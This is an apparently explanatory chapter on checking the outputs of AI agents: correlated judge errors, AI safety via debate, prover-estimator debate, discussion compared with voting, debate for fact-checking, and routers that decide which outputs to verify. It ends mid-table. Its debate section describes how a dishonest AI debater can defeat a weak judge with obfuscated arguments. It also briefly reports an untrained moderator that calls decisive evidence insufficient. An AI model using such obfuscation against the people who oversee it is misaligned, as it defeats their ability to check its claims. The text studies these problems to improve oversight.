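However, the two kinds of model made very similar mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. Some of these apparent errors may be differences in convention, since the human raters followed each benchmark's own instructions while the models often received rewritten criteria. That could explain why the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels on graded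 scales.

The two kinds of model make similar errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident answers and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. With stronger, more expensive language models as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points. The arrangement can save money, but the decision model's confident errors never reach the language model, which would repeat most of them anyway.

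### What gives a verifier new information

Aksu proves that verifiers working from the same evidence can't produce a more reliable decision than the best possible judgment of that evidence. A panel can exceed this limit only if at least one verifier has information that the others lack.

Running code can supply information that doesn't depend on whether a model finds the code plausible. In TheoremForge, models used Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs, which produced 11 percent of the proofs the system found. A panel of language models then rejected 37 of the 289 proved statements by majority vote because their meaning seemed wrong. The proof checker could not have caught those faults, though the panel would have been poor at checking the proofs themselves. Using both methods covers more kinds of error than expanding either one.

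Looking up the source is the most useful check for a factual claim such as the dose. In the *HALLMARK* tests described earlier, database lookups worked well when a language model then checked only the unclear cases. GPT-5.1 raised many false alarms when it searched the databases itself, so a verifier needs to interpret a failed search correctly. A lookup adds little if the verifier opens the same outdated page as the author.

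Withholding the author's reasoning may keep a verifier from repeating the author's mistake, but the evidence is indirect. Han cites *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. This supports checking in a separate session that presents the output as somebody else's work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning.

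Verifiers sometimes need to see the reasoning behind a claim. They can check a dose without the notes that led to it, but a mathematical proof consists of its reasoning. Nie and colleagues kept the full solution available at every stage because earlier work had found that judging fragments out of context can cause false alarms.

Choosing models from different developers is the easiest change to make, and Han recommends it along with different tools and sources. *Nine Judges* gives less reason for confidence in it. Each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors combined models from two different developers. When the panel kept only the best model from each developer, its effective number of votes on MNLI fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Adding a model from another developer may still help on a particular task, but a team should measure how much the models' errors overlap before relying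 on it.

Giving each verifier different evidence addresses the cause of the blind spot more directly. Suppose three verifiers have accepted a dose from the same worker's notes, and a tenth of wrong doses fool them all. About 0.80 percent of accepted doses are wrong, and a fourth verifier that reads the same notes would only reduce that to 0.73 percent. If the fourth instead opens the current prescribing information and catches 80 percent of the remaining errors, including those that fooled the others, the share falls to about 0.16 percent. The expected loss on an accepted dose is then about $8, so the team no longer needs to pay a person $20 to check it.

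## Debate over claims that have no answer key

A verifier can look up the maximum dose, but not whether the drug is worth giving to patients with mild cases (claim C). Designers often use debate for such claims, hoping that agents who argue with one another will raise evidence and objections that a single verifier would miss. "Debate" refers to two quite different procedures, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

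### Assigned opponents and open discussion

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adversarial debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents give opposing answers and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information, and that agent wins. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

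In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped early would have chosen Bali after the first two answers, without knowing about the passport, or Alaska after Alice's objection, without knowing about the expedited service.

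Cooperative discussion has no assigned sides and often no judge. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) describes the standard method, which goes back to Du and colleagues, among others. Several agents answer independently, read one another's answers and arguments, revise their own, and vote. Suppose three agents put a drug's maximum dose at 40 milligrams and two put it at 80. One of the two may switch to 40 because the others' arguments show that it used the limit for hospital patients. It may also switch just because it is outnumbered. The vote is four to one either way, so the tally doesn't show why the agent switched.

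In an adversarial debate, an agent that concedes loses, so the disagreement lasts until the judge rules, whereas agents in a discussion can concede at any point.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Adversarial debate is attractive because the judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one agent writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The coding agent traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The coding agent cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

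Irving and colleagues made this idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that solving them takes. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one agent supplies a solution for H to check, the pair can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a second agent may object, the first agent wins a debate over question q when

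there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which extends debate to more problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

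Another example is counting the prime numbers below one million. Suppose Alice gives a false count. She must also give a count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. At least one of these two counts must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one primality test instead of a million.

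*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the queries the judge must make to the transcript of such a debate. Even if that number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, debate can decide everything in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each question length. In theory, then, the amount the judge must read grows only very slowly as questions get longer.

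These results assume that both debaters play perfectly, which real models do not. The larger proposal also rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. The judge must be right about the last disputed step, and any evidence the debaters reveal must be genuine. Two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

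The first experiment met the last condition by design. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite later experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, both from 2024, as positive signs that debate between language models can make a model judge more accurate on standard datasets. Shu reads Khan and colleagues' result more narrowly, as showing that persuasion can help when the debaters are strong.

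### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can defeat the procedure by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which, so he can only guess and Alice will probably win. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

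In prover-estimator debate, the proposed remedy, Alice (the prover) splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) gives the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right, and loses if she got it wrong.

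Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither agent can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims, his next error is about one point. Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw she can't locate.

An honest prover can lose the debate when her argument is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a correct argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 51 percent of the studies were favourable,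 ρ would be 51, and a 1 percent chance of error in each study could mean a 51 percent chance that the conclusion is wrong. The protocol would reject such an argument even if it were correct. That seems the right error to make when accepting a false claim would do serious harm, but it means the protocol may not help with close calls, where people most want help.

The bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The proof assumes idealised debaters and does not show how closely trained models would follow the protocol.

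### Discussion compared with a plain vote

Cooperative discussion has been tested in many more experiments, and most of the results are discouraging. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussing answers from the effect of having several answers. They gave five copies of a small model questions from seven tests and took a majority vote, either immediately or after rounds of discussion.

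| Procedure | Average accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads every answer | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, every agent reads every answer | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only some answers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

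Voting without discussion scored highest with both models, Qwen and Llama. With Qwen, six of the nine versions of discussion that Choi and colleagues tried did worse on average than a single agent. Much of Qwen's gap between voting and discussion came from the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of full discussion scored 76. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.2 percent with voting and 73.4 with discussion, while Llama still scored about 2.5 points higher with voting.

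Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each agent holds points for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of its points. After reading the group's answers, it adds one point for each. Suppose five agents all start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60 percent of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right, so after one round an agent has an average of 6 points for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, which is still 60 percent. Four right answers would raise the share to 70 percent, and only one would lower it to 40. But the expected share stays at 60 percent however many rounds follow, so mathematicians would call it a martingale.

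In this model, discussion can even make the agents' vote slightly less accurate. A vote of the five agents before they talk is right 68.3 percent of the time, because some of their independent errors cancel out. After one round of discussion, each agent is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but a vote is right only 66.7 percent of the time, because all five have read the same answers and tend to err together.

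The proof assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that could tell a good argument from a bad one would move toward the truth on average, and the martingale would no longer describe it. The dispute about discussion is therefore over whether models respond to the quality of an argument or only to the number of agents behind it.

### How discussion removes useful disagreement

Shu's experiment suggests that the number of judges who hold a view counts for far more. Seven models from seven developers judged whether programs were correct, with a full test suite as ground truth. They first judged alone, then went through three more rounds in which each judge read the other six verdicts and short excerpts of the reasoning behind them. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent in the first of these rounds and reached 99.3 percent by the third. Accuracy changed by less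 than one point in the first round, and 96.3 percent of the changed verdicts followed the majority the judges saw.

Argument contributed little even to this convergence. Asking the judges to reconsider, without showing them the other judges' responses, produced 80 percent of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the others' verdicts without the reasoning produced 92 percent of the rise. Adding the reasoning raised unanimity by another 4.3 percentage points.

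Agreement of this kind weakens later checks. An outside verifier that replaces one judge's vote can change a seven-judge panel's decision only when the judges split four to three. Shu tried this by replacing each judge in turn with a program that ran a fifth of each problem's tests. Before discussion, the program changed only 8 of 2,037 decisions, all for the better. After one round of discussion, it changed none. The panel also lost dissent as a warning sign of error. At least one judge had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's errors before discussion, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

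These figures come from fairly easy cases. Only 291 of the 600 programs received a readable verdict from every judge in every round, and the judges had disagreed much more about the others. Most of the unreadable verdicts came from one model, and removing it left the pattern unchanged. A team that uses discussion should therefore record the agents' separate votes and run its outside checks before any agent reads another's answer. The same applies when a system only asks its judges to reconsider, since a second look alone caused most of the damage.

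Discussion also can't supply evidence that none of the agents has. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, in the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, judge whether supplied text supported a claim. Their second-round arguments added little to the first round, with a median semantic distance of 0.07, where zero means no new content. Changing the instructions did not remove the shared errors either. Of 120 test items, 49 stayed wrong under every wording Ji tried.

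The study offers less evidence on whether discussion raises accuracy. Ji's panel scored between 8.5 points above and 4.4 points below a single judge, depending on the dataset, but the single judge was the smaller GPT-5 mini. On the dataset where the panel gained 8.5 points, it scored 1.3 points below a reasoning model. One comparison kept the panel's model fixed, and its result favours discussion. On a set of Wikipedia claims, agents were right 83.6 percent of the time when they could read the earlier round and 78.8 percent when they could not.

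### When discussion beats a vote

Discussion can help most when some agent has the right answer but the vote misses it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their account in *When Debate Helps* around these cases. Discussion improves accuracy when it recovers an outvoted right answer or produces one that no agent had at first, and it reduces accuracy when it overturns a right majority. Suppose a vote is right on 72 of 100 questions, and on another 12 the right answer is in the minority. Recovering half of those 12 would gain 6 questions, but overturning 6 of the 72 right majorities would cancel the gain.

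Their experiments used two small models, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. To get agents with different strengths, they added a little random noise to the weights of copies of each model, and chose groups of four whose right answers overlapped little. One Qwen group answered 300 questions on academic subjects. Before discussion, its majority was right on 72.3 percent and at least one agent was right on 84.0 percent, so recovering the right answers that the majority had missed could add up to 11.7 points. Five rounds of discussion and a final judgment raised accuracy to 76.3 percent. By then, at least one agent was right on only 76.3 percent of the questions. The agents had abandoned the remaining right answers before the final judgment could select them, the same loss of dissent that Shu measured.

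Zhao and colleagues also tested whether arguments matter. They took the reasoning behind right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answer itself, and matched the passages in length. In all four combinations of model and test, sound reasoning moved the reader further toward the right answer than unsound reasoning. These models were doing more than counting, so the martingale doesn't fully describe them. Shu's judges saw at most 400 characters of each argument, which may partly explain why reasoning made so little difference there.

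The overall gains were modest and uneven. With matched computing budgets, ordinary discussion among four agents averaged 74.8 percent on eight tests with Qwen, compared with 71.6 percent for a vote over 20 attempts. Most of that lead came from one 60-question test of moral reasoning. With OLMo, discussion led 60.1 to 58.2 percent. On competition mathematics, the OLMo groups' first vote had rejected a correct answer given by a minority of agents on 3 to 6 percent of questions, but the groups were less accurate after discussion than in that first vote. Zhao and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that debate is generally better than voting.

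For debate to help, the agents must propose different answers, at least one answer must be right, and the final judge must recognise it before the other agents talk its supporter out of it. A team can measure the first two conditions by counting how often a minority of agents was right on old questions with known answers.

### Debates about disputed facts

Fact-checking comes closer to claim C, because the evidence on a disputed claim often conflicts. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system modelled on a trial. One agent argues for the claim and another against it, and both can search a collection of medical abstracts for new evidence in every round. They then swap sides and argue again, which tests whether their arguments depend on the evidence or on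 the side they were given. Three judges built on different models vote on the verdict.

PROClaim, a courtroom-style debate, was right on 81.7 percent of 120 claims about COVID-19, compared with 71.7 percent for a simpler debate. Much of the advantage seems to come from the searches. Without new searches during the debate, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, while the judges agreed with one another more often. But a single call to GPT-5 mini with retrieved evidence scored 85.8 percent, which is five more correct claims than PROClaim and could be due to chance. Even so, PROClaim used about 211,000 tokens per claim, and the experiment gives no sign that this produced better verdicts than one good model with retrieved evidence.

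In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results with DebateCV, in which a moderator reads up to three rounds of argument and then gives a verdict. They tested it on 500 real claims from fact-checking organisations. The permitted verdicts included "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" as well as "supported" and "refuted". One claim was that an Australian state premier had sold water rights to China. One debater pointed to Chinese holdings of water rights and the other to the lack of any approved sale. The moderator correctly found that neither debater had evidence of a transaction, while two single-agent systems had called the claim false.

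With evidence from an automatic search, DebateCV was right 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for the best system without debate. This result required a specially trained moderator. Without the training, the same model scored 53.8 percent as moderator, well below the 62.4 percent it achieved by reasoning without a debate. The untrained moderator tended to call decisive evidence insufficient, perhaps to avoid contradicting either debater. Even here, the moderator learned to settle debates from an answer key, because its training used 3,068 claims whose correct verdicts human fact-checkers had already established.

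In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025) used debate more sparingly. Their system retrieves up to ten articles about a health claim and has a model decide whether each supports or refutes it. Each relevant article gets a weight from 0 to 6, according to how many standard parts of a scientific paper it contains, such as an experimental setup or a statement of limitations. The agreement score is the supporting weight minus the refuting weight, divided by the total weight. A debate starts only if the score lies between −0.7 and 0.7, so neither side has 85 percent of the weight.

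| Test | Claims settled without debate | F1 score, no debates | F1 score, with debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (claims from medical abstracts) | 64.9% | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| TREC-Health (consumer questions) | 50.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| HealthFC (everyday health claims) | 58.1% | 74.3 | 82.4 |

The F1 score combines the share of a system's verdicts of each kind that are right with the share of claims of that kind that it finds. Debate helped on two tests and hurt on SciFact. It may help more with everyday claims, where articles of very different quality disagree, but three tests are too few to establish that. The weights are also a crude guide to quality, since a badly designed trial can have every section of a proper paper.

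All of these tests needed labels for scoring, so they show how often debate finds an answer that somebody has already established, but not that it works where no label can exist. Their scoring rules also sometimes hide the fact that a claim couldn't be settled. PROClaim's judges could return "inconclusive", but the scoring counted this as "supported", on the principle that a claim stands until someone refutes it. Under that rule, if the judges couldn't tell whether the drug in claim C helps, the result would be a recommendation to prescribe it.

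### Three reasons why a claim stays open

A claim can lack an answer key for different reasons, and each calls for a different output.

**An answer exists, but checking it fully would take more time or money than the team has.** An example is whether any of 400 patient records in a trial contradicts the trial's published summary. The theory of adversarial debate fits this case best, because opponents can narrow the dispute to one record that a person can read. The system should give a verdict, and the team can measure how reliable such verdicts are by checking a few claims in full. If the debaters can't narrow the dispute to something the team has the time and money to check, the system should give a probability instead.

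Some claims have no answer yet because the evidence is missing. For example, if no trial has followed patients with mild cases for longer than a year, nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. More argument won't fill the gap, and a confident verdict would mislead. The moderator should instead give a probability or a range and say what evidence would narrow it. "Not enough evidence" is a correct answer here, but a moderator trained to be decisive may lose the ability to give it, so a team should test its moderator on undecided claims.

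Doctors who accept every figure in the trials can still disagree about claim C, that the drug is "worth it", because they hold different values. A verdict would implicitly impose one set of values. A probability would be no better, because it is unclear what a 70 percent chance that the drug is "worth it" would mean. The system should instead list the facts both sides accept, the facts they contest, and the value judgments that lead to each conclusion.

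Many real claims mix all three, so a system has to separate the parts first. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for doing this. The record states what kind of claim an agent is making, what evidence that kind requires, what is missing, and whether to defer the decision. It also distinguishes claims that two things occur together, that one causes the other, and that somebody ought to act. The proposal is conceptual, with no results showing that such records improve decisions, but the distinctions are useful even without the software.

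### What a debate can do for claim C

Claim C contains at least three claims: that patients with mild cases who took the drug did better than those who didn't, that the drug caused the difference, and that doctors should therefore prescribe it. A verifier can check the first against the published trials. The second depends on how the trials were designed. Debaters assigned to opposing sides could usefully argue about it, since their dispute may come down to a checkable point, such as whether the trial randomized patients. The third, whether doctors should prescribe the drug, also depends on values.

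Suppose both debaters agree that the drug causes lasting fatigue in 5 of every 100 patients with mild cases. They disagree about how many hospital stays it prevents, and the trials are consistent with anything from 0.5 to 2 per 100 patients. If the drug prevents 2, it is worth giving only if a hospital stay is at least 2.5 times as bad as a case of lasting fatigue. If it prevents 0.5, a hospital stay has to be at least 10 times as bad. The dispute can then be summarized as two questions: how many hospital stays the drug prevents, and how bad a stay is compared with lasting fatigue.

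| How much worse a hospital stay is than lasting fatigue | Is the drug worth giving? |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 times | No, even on the most favourable estimate |
| 2.5 to 10 times | It depends on the true benefit |
| More than 10 times | Yes, even on the least favourable estimate |

This is more useful to the clinic than a model judge's verdict because it separates the question for researchers from the question for doctors and patients. It also shows that a larger trial could change the decision only for people in the middle row.

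To produce the map, the team could first have several agents assess the trials separately and record their answers before any discussion. Two debaters would then argue for and against prescribing the drug, each doing its own searches, and swap sides for a second debate. A judge, either a model or a person, would rule only on factual points and list the value judgments without settling them. The team should look up any trial result a debater cites, as it does the maximum dose, because a persuasive argument can rest on a misquoted figure.

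Someone with medical responsibility then decides how the clinic will weigh the two harms. The writing and summary agents have to state that the conclusion depends on this decision. If the one-page summary says only that the drug is worth giving to patients with mild cases, readers will mistake a value judgment for a finding.

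## Choosing which outputs to check on a limited budget

Panels, debates and human reviews cost too much to run on every output, so a team has to choose which outputs get them. Stake tiers show how bad an error would be. To choose well, the team also has to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong and how much a check would reduce that risk.

### Signals that an output may be wrong

The easiest signal to get is a model's stated confidence in its own answer, but it is a poor guide to which outputs need checking. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) found that wrong answers often had high confidence scores, sometimes higher than those of right answers, as did many answers with hesitant or shallow reasoning.

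Disagreement between agents is more informative, but it requires a second attempt and misses the errors they share. Past error rates also help. If an agent has got 8 percent of its doses wrong and 1 percent of its dates, a new dose from that agent deserves more suspicion than a new date. But estimating those rates requires checking enough old outputs against ground truth.

Features of the task and the answer can reveal errors without a second attempt. *BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) lists several warning signs for questions about company accounts, such as an answer in dollars when the question asks for a percentage, or a formula without the numbers that go into it. In the drug report, similar signs would be a dose without a unit or a figure without a source.

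### How a router picks a check

A router is a program that uses such signals to decide which check an output gets. Jenq and Shen, of the financial data company PitchBook, built one that can accept an answer unchecked, run a light check that corrects only obvious slips, or run a full check. In the full check, a model solves the problem again without access to the first answer, a calculator does the arithmetic, and the system compares the results.

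To train the router, they ran all three options on old questions with known answers. For each question, the best option was the one with the highest value of

Correct − λ · Cost

where Correct is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, Cost depends on the tokens used, and λ sets how much accuracy a token has to buy. If the first answer was already right, the best option was to leave it alone. If only the full check corrected it, the full check was best unless its cost outweighed the gain. The router then learned to predict the best option from signals available before any check.

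To reflect the stakes, λ should equal the price of a unit of computation divided by L, the cost of a wrong answer. Training a router with a single λ therefore assigns the same cost to every error. A wrong maximum dose costs $5,000 and a wrong approval year costs $2, so λ should be 2,500 times smaller for the dose. Jenq and Shen trained a separate router for each of 26 values of λ, and a team could do the same for each of its stake tiers.

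### Why the likeliest errors are not always worth checking first

Suppose nine agents split five to four on a claim where an error would cost $2, and a check would reduce the chance of error by 30 percentage points. The check is worth 0.30 × $2 = $0.60. If the same agents agree unanimously on a claim where an error would cost $5,000, and a check would reduce the chance of error by only 8 points, that check is worth 0.08 × $5,000 = $400. A rule that sends the closest votes to the verifier would choose the first claim, even though checking the second is worth more.

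The check must also be able to correct the error. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fan and colleagues' single agent was wrong 23.4 percent of the time. A debate among three agents corrected about half of these errors, but it also changed right answers to wrong ones on 6.6 percent of all questions. A router that perfectly identified wrong answers would still use about half its debates on errors that debate could not fix.

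### A model with nine votes

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, by Ramesh Krishnamaneni and Muralidhar Kurni, calculates exactly how the value of a check depends on the vote. In its model, nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90 percent of cases, each worker errs independently 20 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent, a shared failure, such as a misleading source, raises every worker's error rate to 80 percent. A verifier that errs 2 percent of the time in either situation can overrule the majority. The system can observe the vote margin but not whether a shared failure has occurred.

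The gain from a check is the majority's error rate at that margin minus the verifier's error rate. The table gives their formula's results for this case and for a more severe one, in which workers err 90 percent of the time during a shared failure.

| Vote | Margin | Majority wrong (80% case) | Points removed by a check | Majority wrong (90% case) | Points removed by a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
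| 5–4 | 1 | 26.0% | 24.0 | 20.8% | 18.8 |
| 6–3 | 3 | 11.2% | 9.2 | 4.2% | 2.2 |
| 7–2 | 5 | 10.1% | 8.1 | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| 8–1 | 7 | 10.0% | 8.0 | 12.5% | 10.5 |
| 9–0 | 9 | 10.0% | 8.0 | 24.3% | 22.3 |

In the severe case, a unanimous vote is wrong almost a quarter of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, about 121 produce a unanimous right answer under ordinary conditions. Another 39 produce a unanimous wrong answer during a shared failure, when each worker errs 90 percent of the time and all of them often err together.

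Krishnamaneni and Kurni then compared ways of allocating the same number of checks, which was enough to cover every vote with a margin of three or less.

| Worker error in a shared failure | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Random checks | Closest votes first | Largest gain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 9.06% | 7.93% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.41% | 9.98% | 6.73% |

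Checking the closest votes works better than checking at random in the 80 percent case but worse in the 90 percent case, because there most of the checks go to 6–3 votes, where the majority is nearly always right. Ranking by expected gain means checking every unanimous vote, then every 5–4 vote, and using the few remaining checks on 8–1 votes.

The verifier's own weaknesses matter even more. Suppose workers err 80 percent of the time during a shared failure, and the verifier is always wrong then, perhaps because it reads the same misleading page. Checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80 percent, slightly worse than the 11.57 percent from checking nothing. The verifier corrects the majority's occasional errors under ordinary conditions, but during a shared failure it overturns the few majorities that were right. Checking only the 5–4 votes reduces the error rate to 10.39 percent, and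 checking any others as well raises it.

This model uses synthetic votes and counts all errors equally. When choosing what to check, the cost of an error can matter far more than how close the vote is. Take the earlier mix of 20 doses, where each error costs $5,000, and 980 approval years, where each error costs $2, and suppose the 80 percent case applies to all of them. Checking the roughly 262 outputs with the closest votes would prevent about $3,700 of expected losses. Checking all 20 doses first, and then the years with the closest votes, would prevent about $9,600 with the same number of checks.

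### Routers that decide when to debate

iMAD, Fan and colleagues' router, decides whether a question needs a debate. A single agent answers the question, argues for an alternative answer, and states its confidence in each. A program then extracts 41 features of the text, such as its length, readability and use of hedging words. From these and the stated confidence, a small neural network estimates whether a debate is unnecessary. If its score is below 0.7, three agents debate the question. All the agents in the table ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

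| Test | Share debated by iMAD | Accuracy: no debate / always / iMAD | Tokens per question: no debate / always / iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 13.5% | 76.6 / 81.9 / 82.0% | 653 / 4,034 / 1,300 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.5% | 86.8 / 89.5 / 89.2% | 764 / 3,348 / 1,010 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.9% | 71.3 / 76.4 / 84.8% | 618 / 3,446 / 1,025 |

On MedQA, iMAD matched the accuracy of debating every question while using about a third of the tokens. It skipped some debates that would have corrected a wrong answer, but it avoided most of those that would have overturned a right one. On three tests with questions about images, it debated 4 to 10 percent of questions and was 0.3 to 1.4 points more accurate than debating every question.

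The large gain on GSM8K may not carry over to other systems. The single agent's score of 71 percent is surprisingly low, because Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, scored 91 percent on the same test in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short and left easy errors for a debate to correct.

A router that used only confidence scores did worse on all six tests. On MedQA it scored 79.2 percent with 1,161 tokens per question. But Fan and colleagues used a threshold from that router's original paper without tuning it for their tests.

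iMAD also has a weakness in its training, because its labels record only whether the first answer was right, not whether a debate would have corrected it. Jenq and Shen's labels record what each check achieved, which is closer to what a team needs to know.

### Routing checks on financial answers

Jenq and Shen tested BudgetVerify with six models from the GPT-5.4 and Qwen families on 1,147 FinQA questions about company reports. With all six models, the routers gave more accurate answers than a fixed policy for the same number of tokens. Accuracy rose quickly with the first checks and then levelled off. Sending answers to the full check at random would have raised accuracy in a straight line, so the routers were probably finding answers that checks could correct.

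In some settings, a router matched or beat fully checking every answer. A full check can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The size of the saving is harder to judge. Jenq and Shen plot accuracy against cost but do not tabulate either or report what share of answers each router checked. They picked the best points on each curve using the test questions, which makes the routers look somewhat better than they are. Because the same model wrote and checked each answer, the full check may have repeated some of the original mistakes.

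### Checking the steps of a coding agent

A router can also act during a task, before an early mistake leads to others. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a small model scores each action a coding agent proposes, such as editing a file or running a test. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one.

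Zou and colleagues trained the small model, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, on about 30,000 scored actions. They took situations from successful runs by stronger agents, tried several actions in each, and used GPT-5.6 to score each action given its immediate results. The table covers 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in real software. Costs are relative to running the same agent without checks.

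| What is checked | Tasks solved, MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | Tasks solved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, by untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Three finished attempts, by the agent's own model | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Low-scoring steps only, by SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

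SWE-Verifier requested alternatives on only 3.4 percent of steps with MiniMax and 3.6 percent with DeepSeek, or about one or two steps per task. The saving over checking every step is clearly large, but the gain over no checks is less certain. With MiniMax, the gain was about nine more tasks out of 500, or 1.8 percentage points, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by about one percentage point. The costs also exclude the small model that scores every proposed action. Zou and colleagues treat it as free because it runs locally.

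More checking sometimes made the agent worse. On a harder-to-predict subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 68.5 percent without checks, 72.3 percent when one version of SWE-Verifier intervened on 0.5 percent of steps, and 67.2 percent when it intervened on every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small verifier model was trained on actions that differ greatly from each other, and may be poor at choosing between the similar ones that a single agent proposes.

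In another test, they told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. It solved about 70 percent of the full set, compared with 75.5 percent without checks. Asking for alternatives seems to have disrupted its move from exploring the code to fixing it.

### When the same score means different things

Routers often rank all outputs by one score, which works only if the score means the same thing for every kind of output. Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, using scores based on the probabilities a model gave to its own tokens. "Heteroskedastic" here means that the signal's quality varies between groups of outputs. In the quarter of Qwen3-8B's short programs that took the most resources to check, 71 percent were wrong, but the score was only weakly related to errors.

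Yang compared a single threshold for all outputs with a separate threshold for each of four cost groups. The table gives the hit rate (the share of checks that find an error) when the budget is 20 percent of the cost of checking everything. MBPP contains programming tasks, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Test and model | Random checks | One threshold | One threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|
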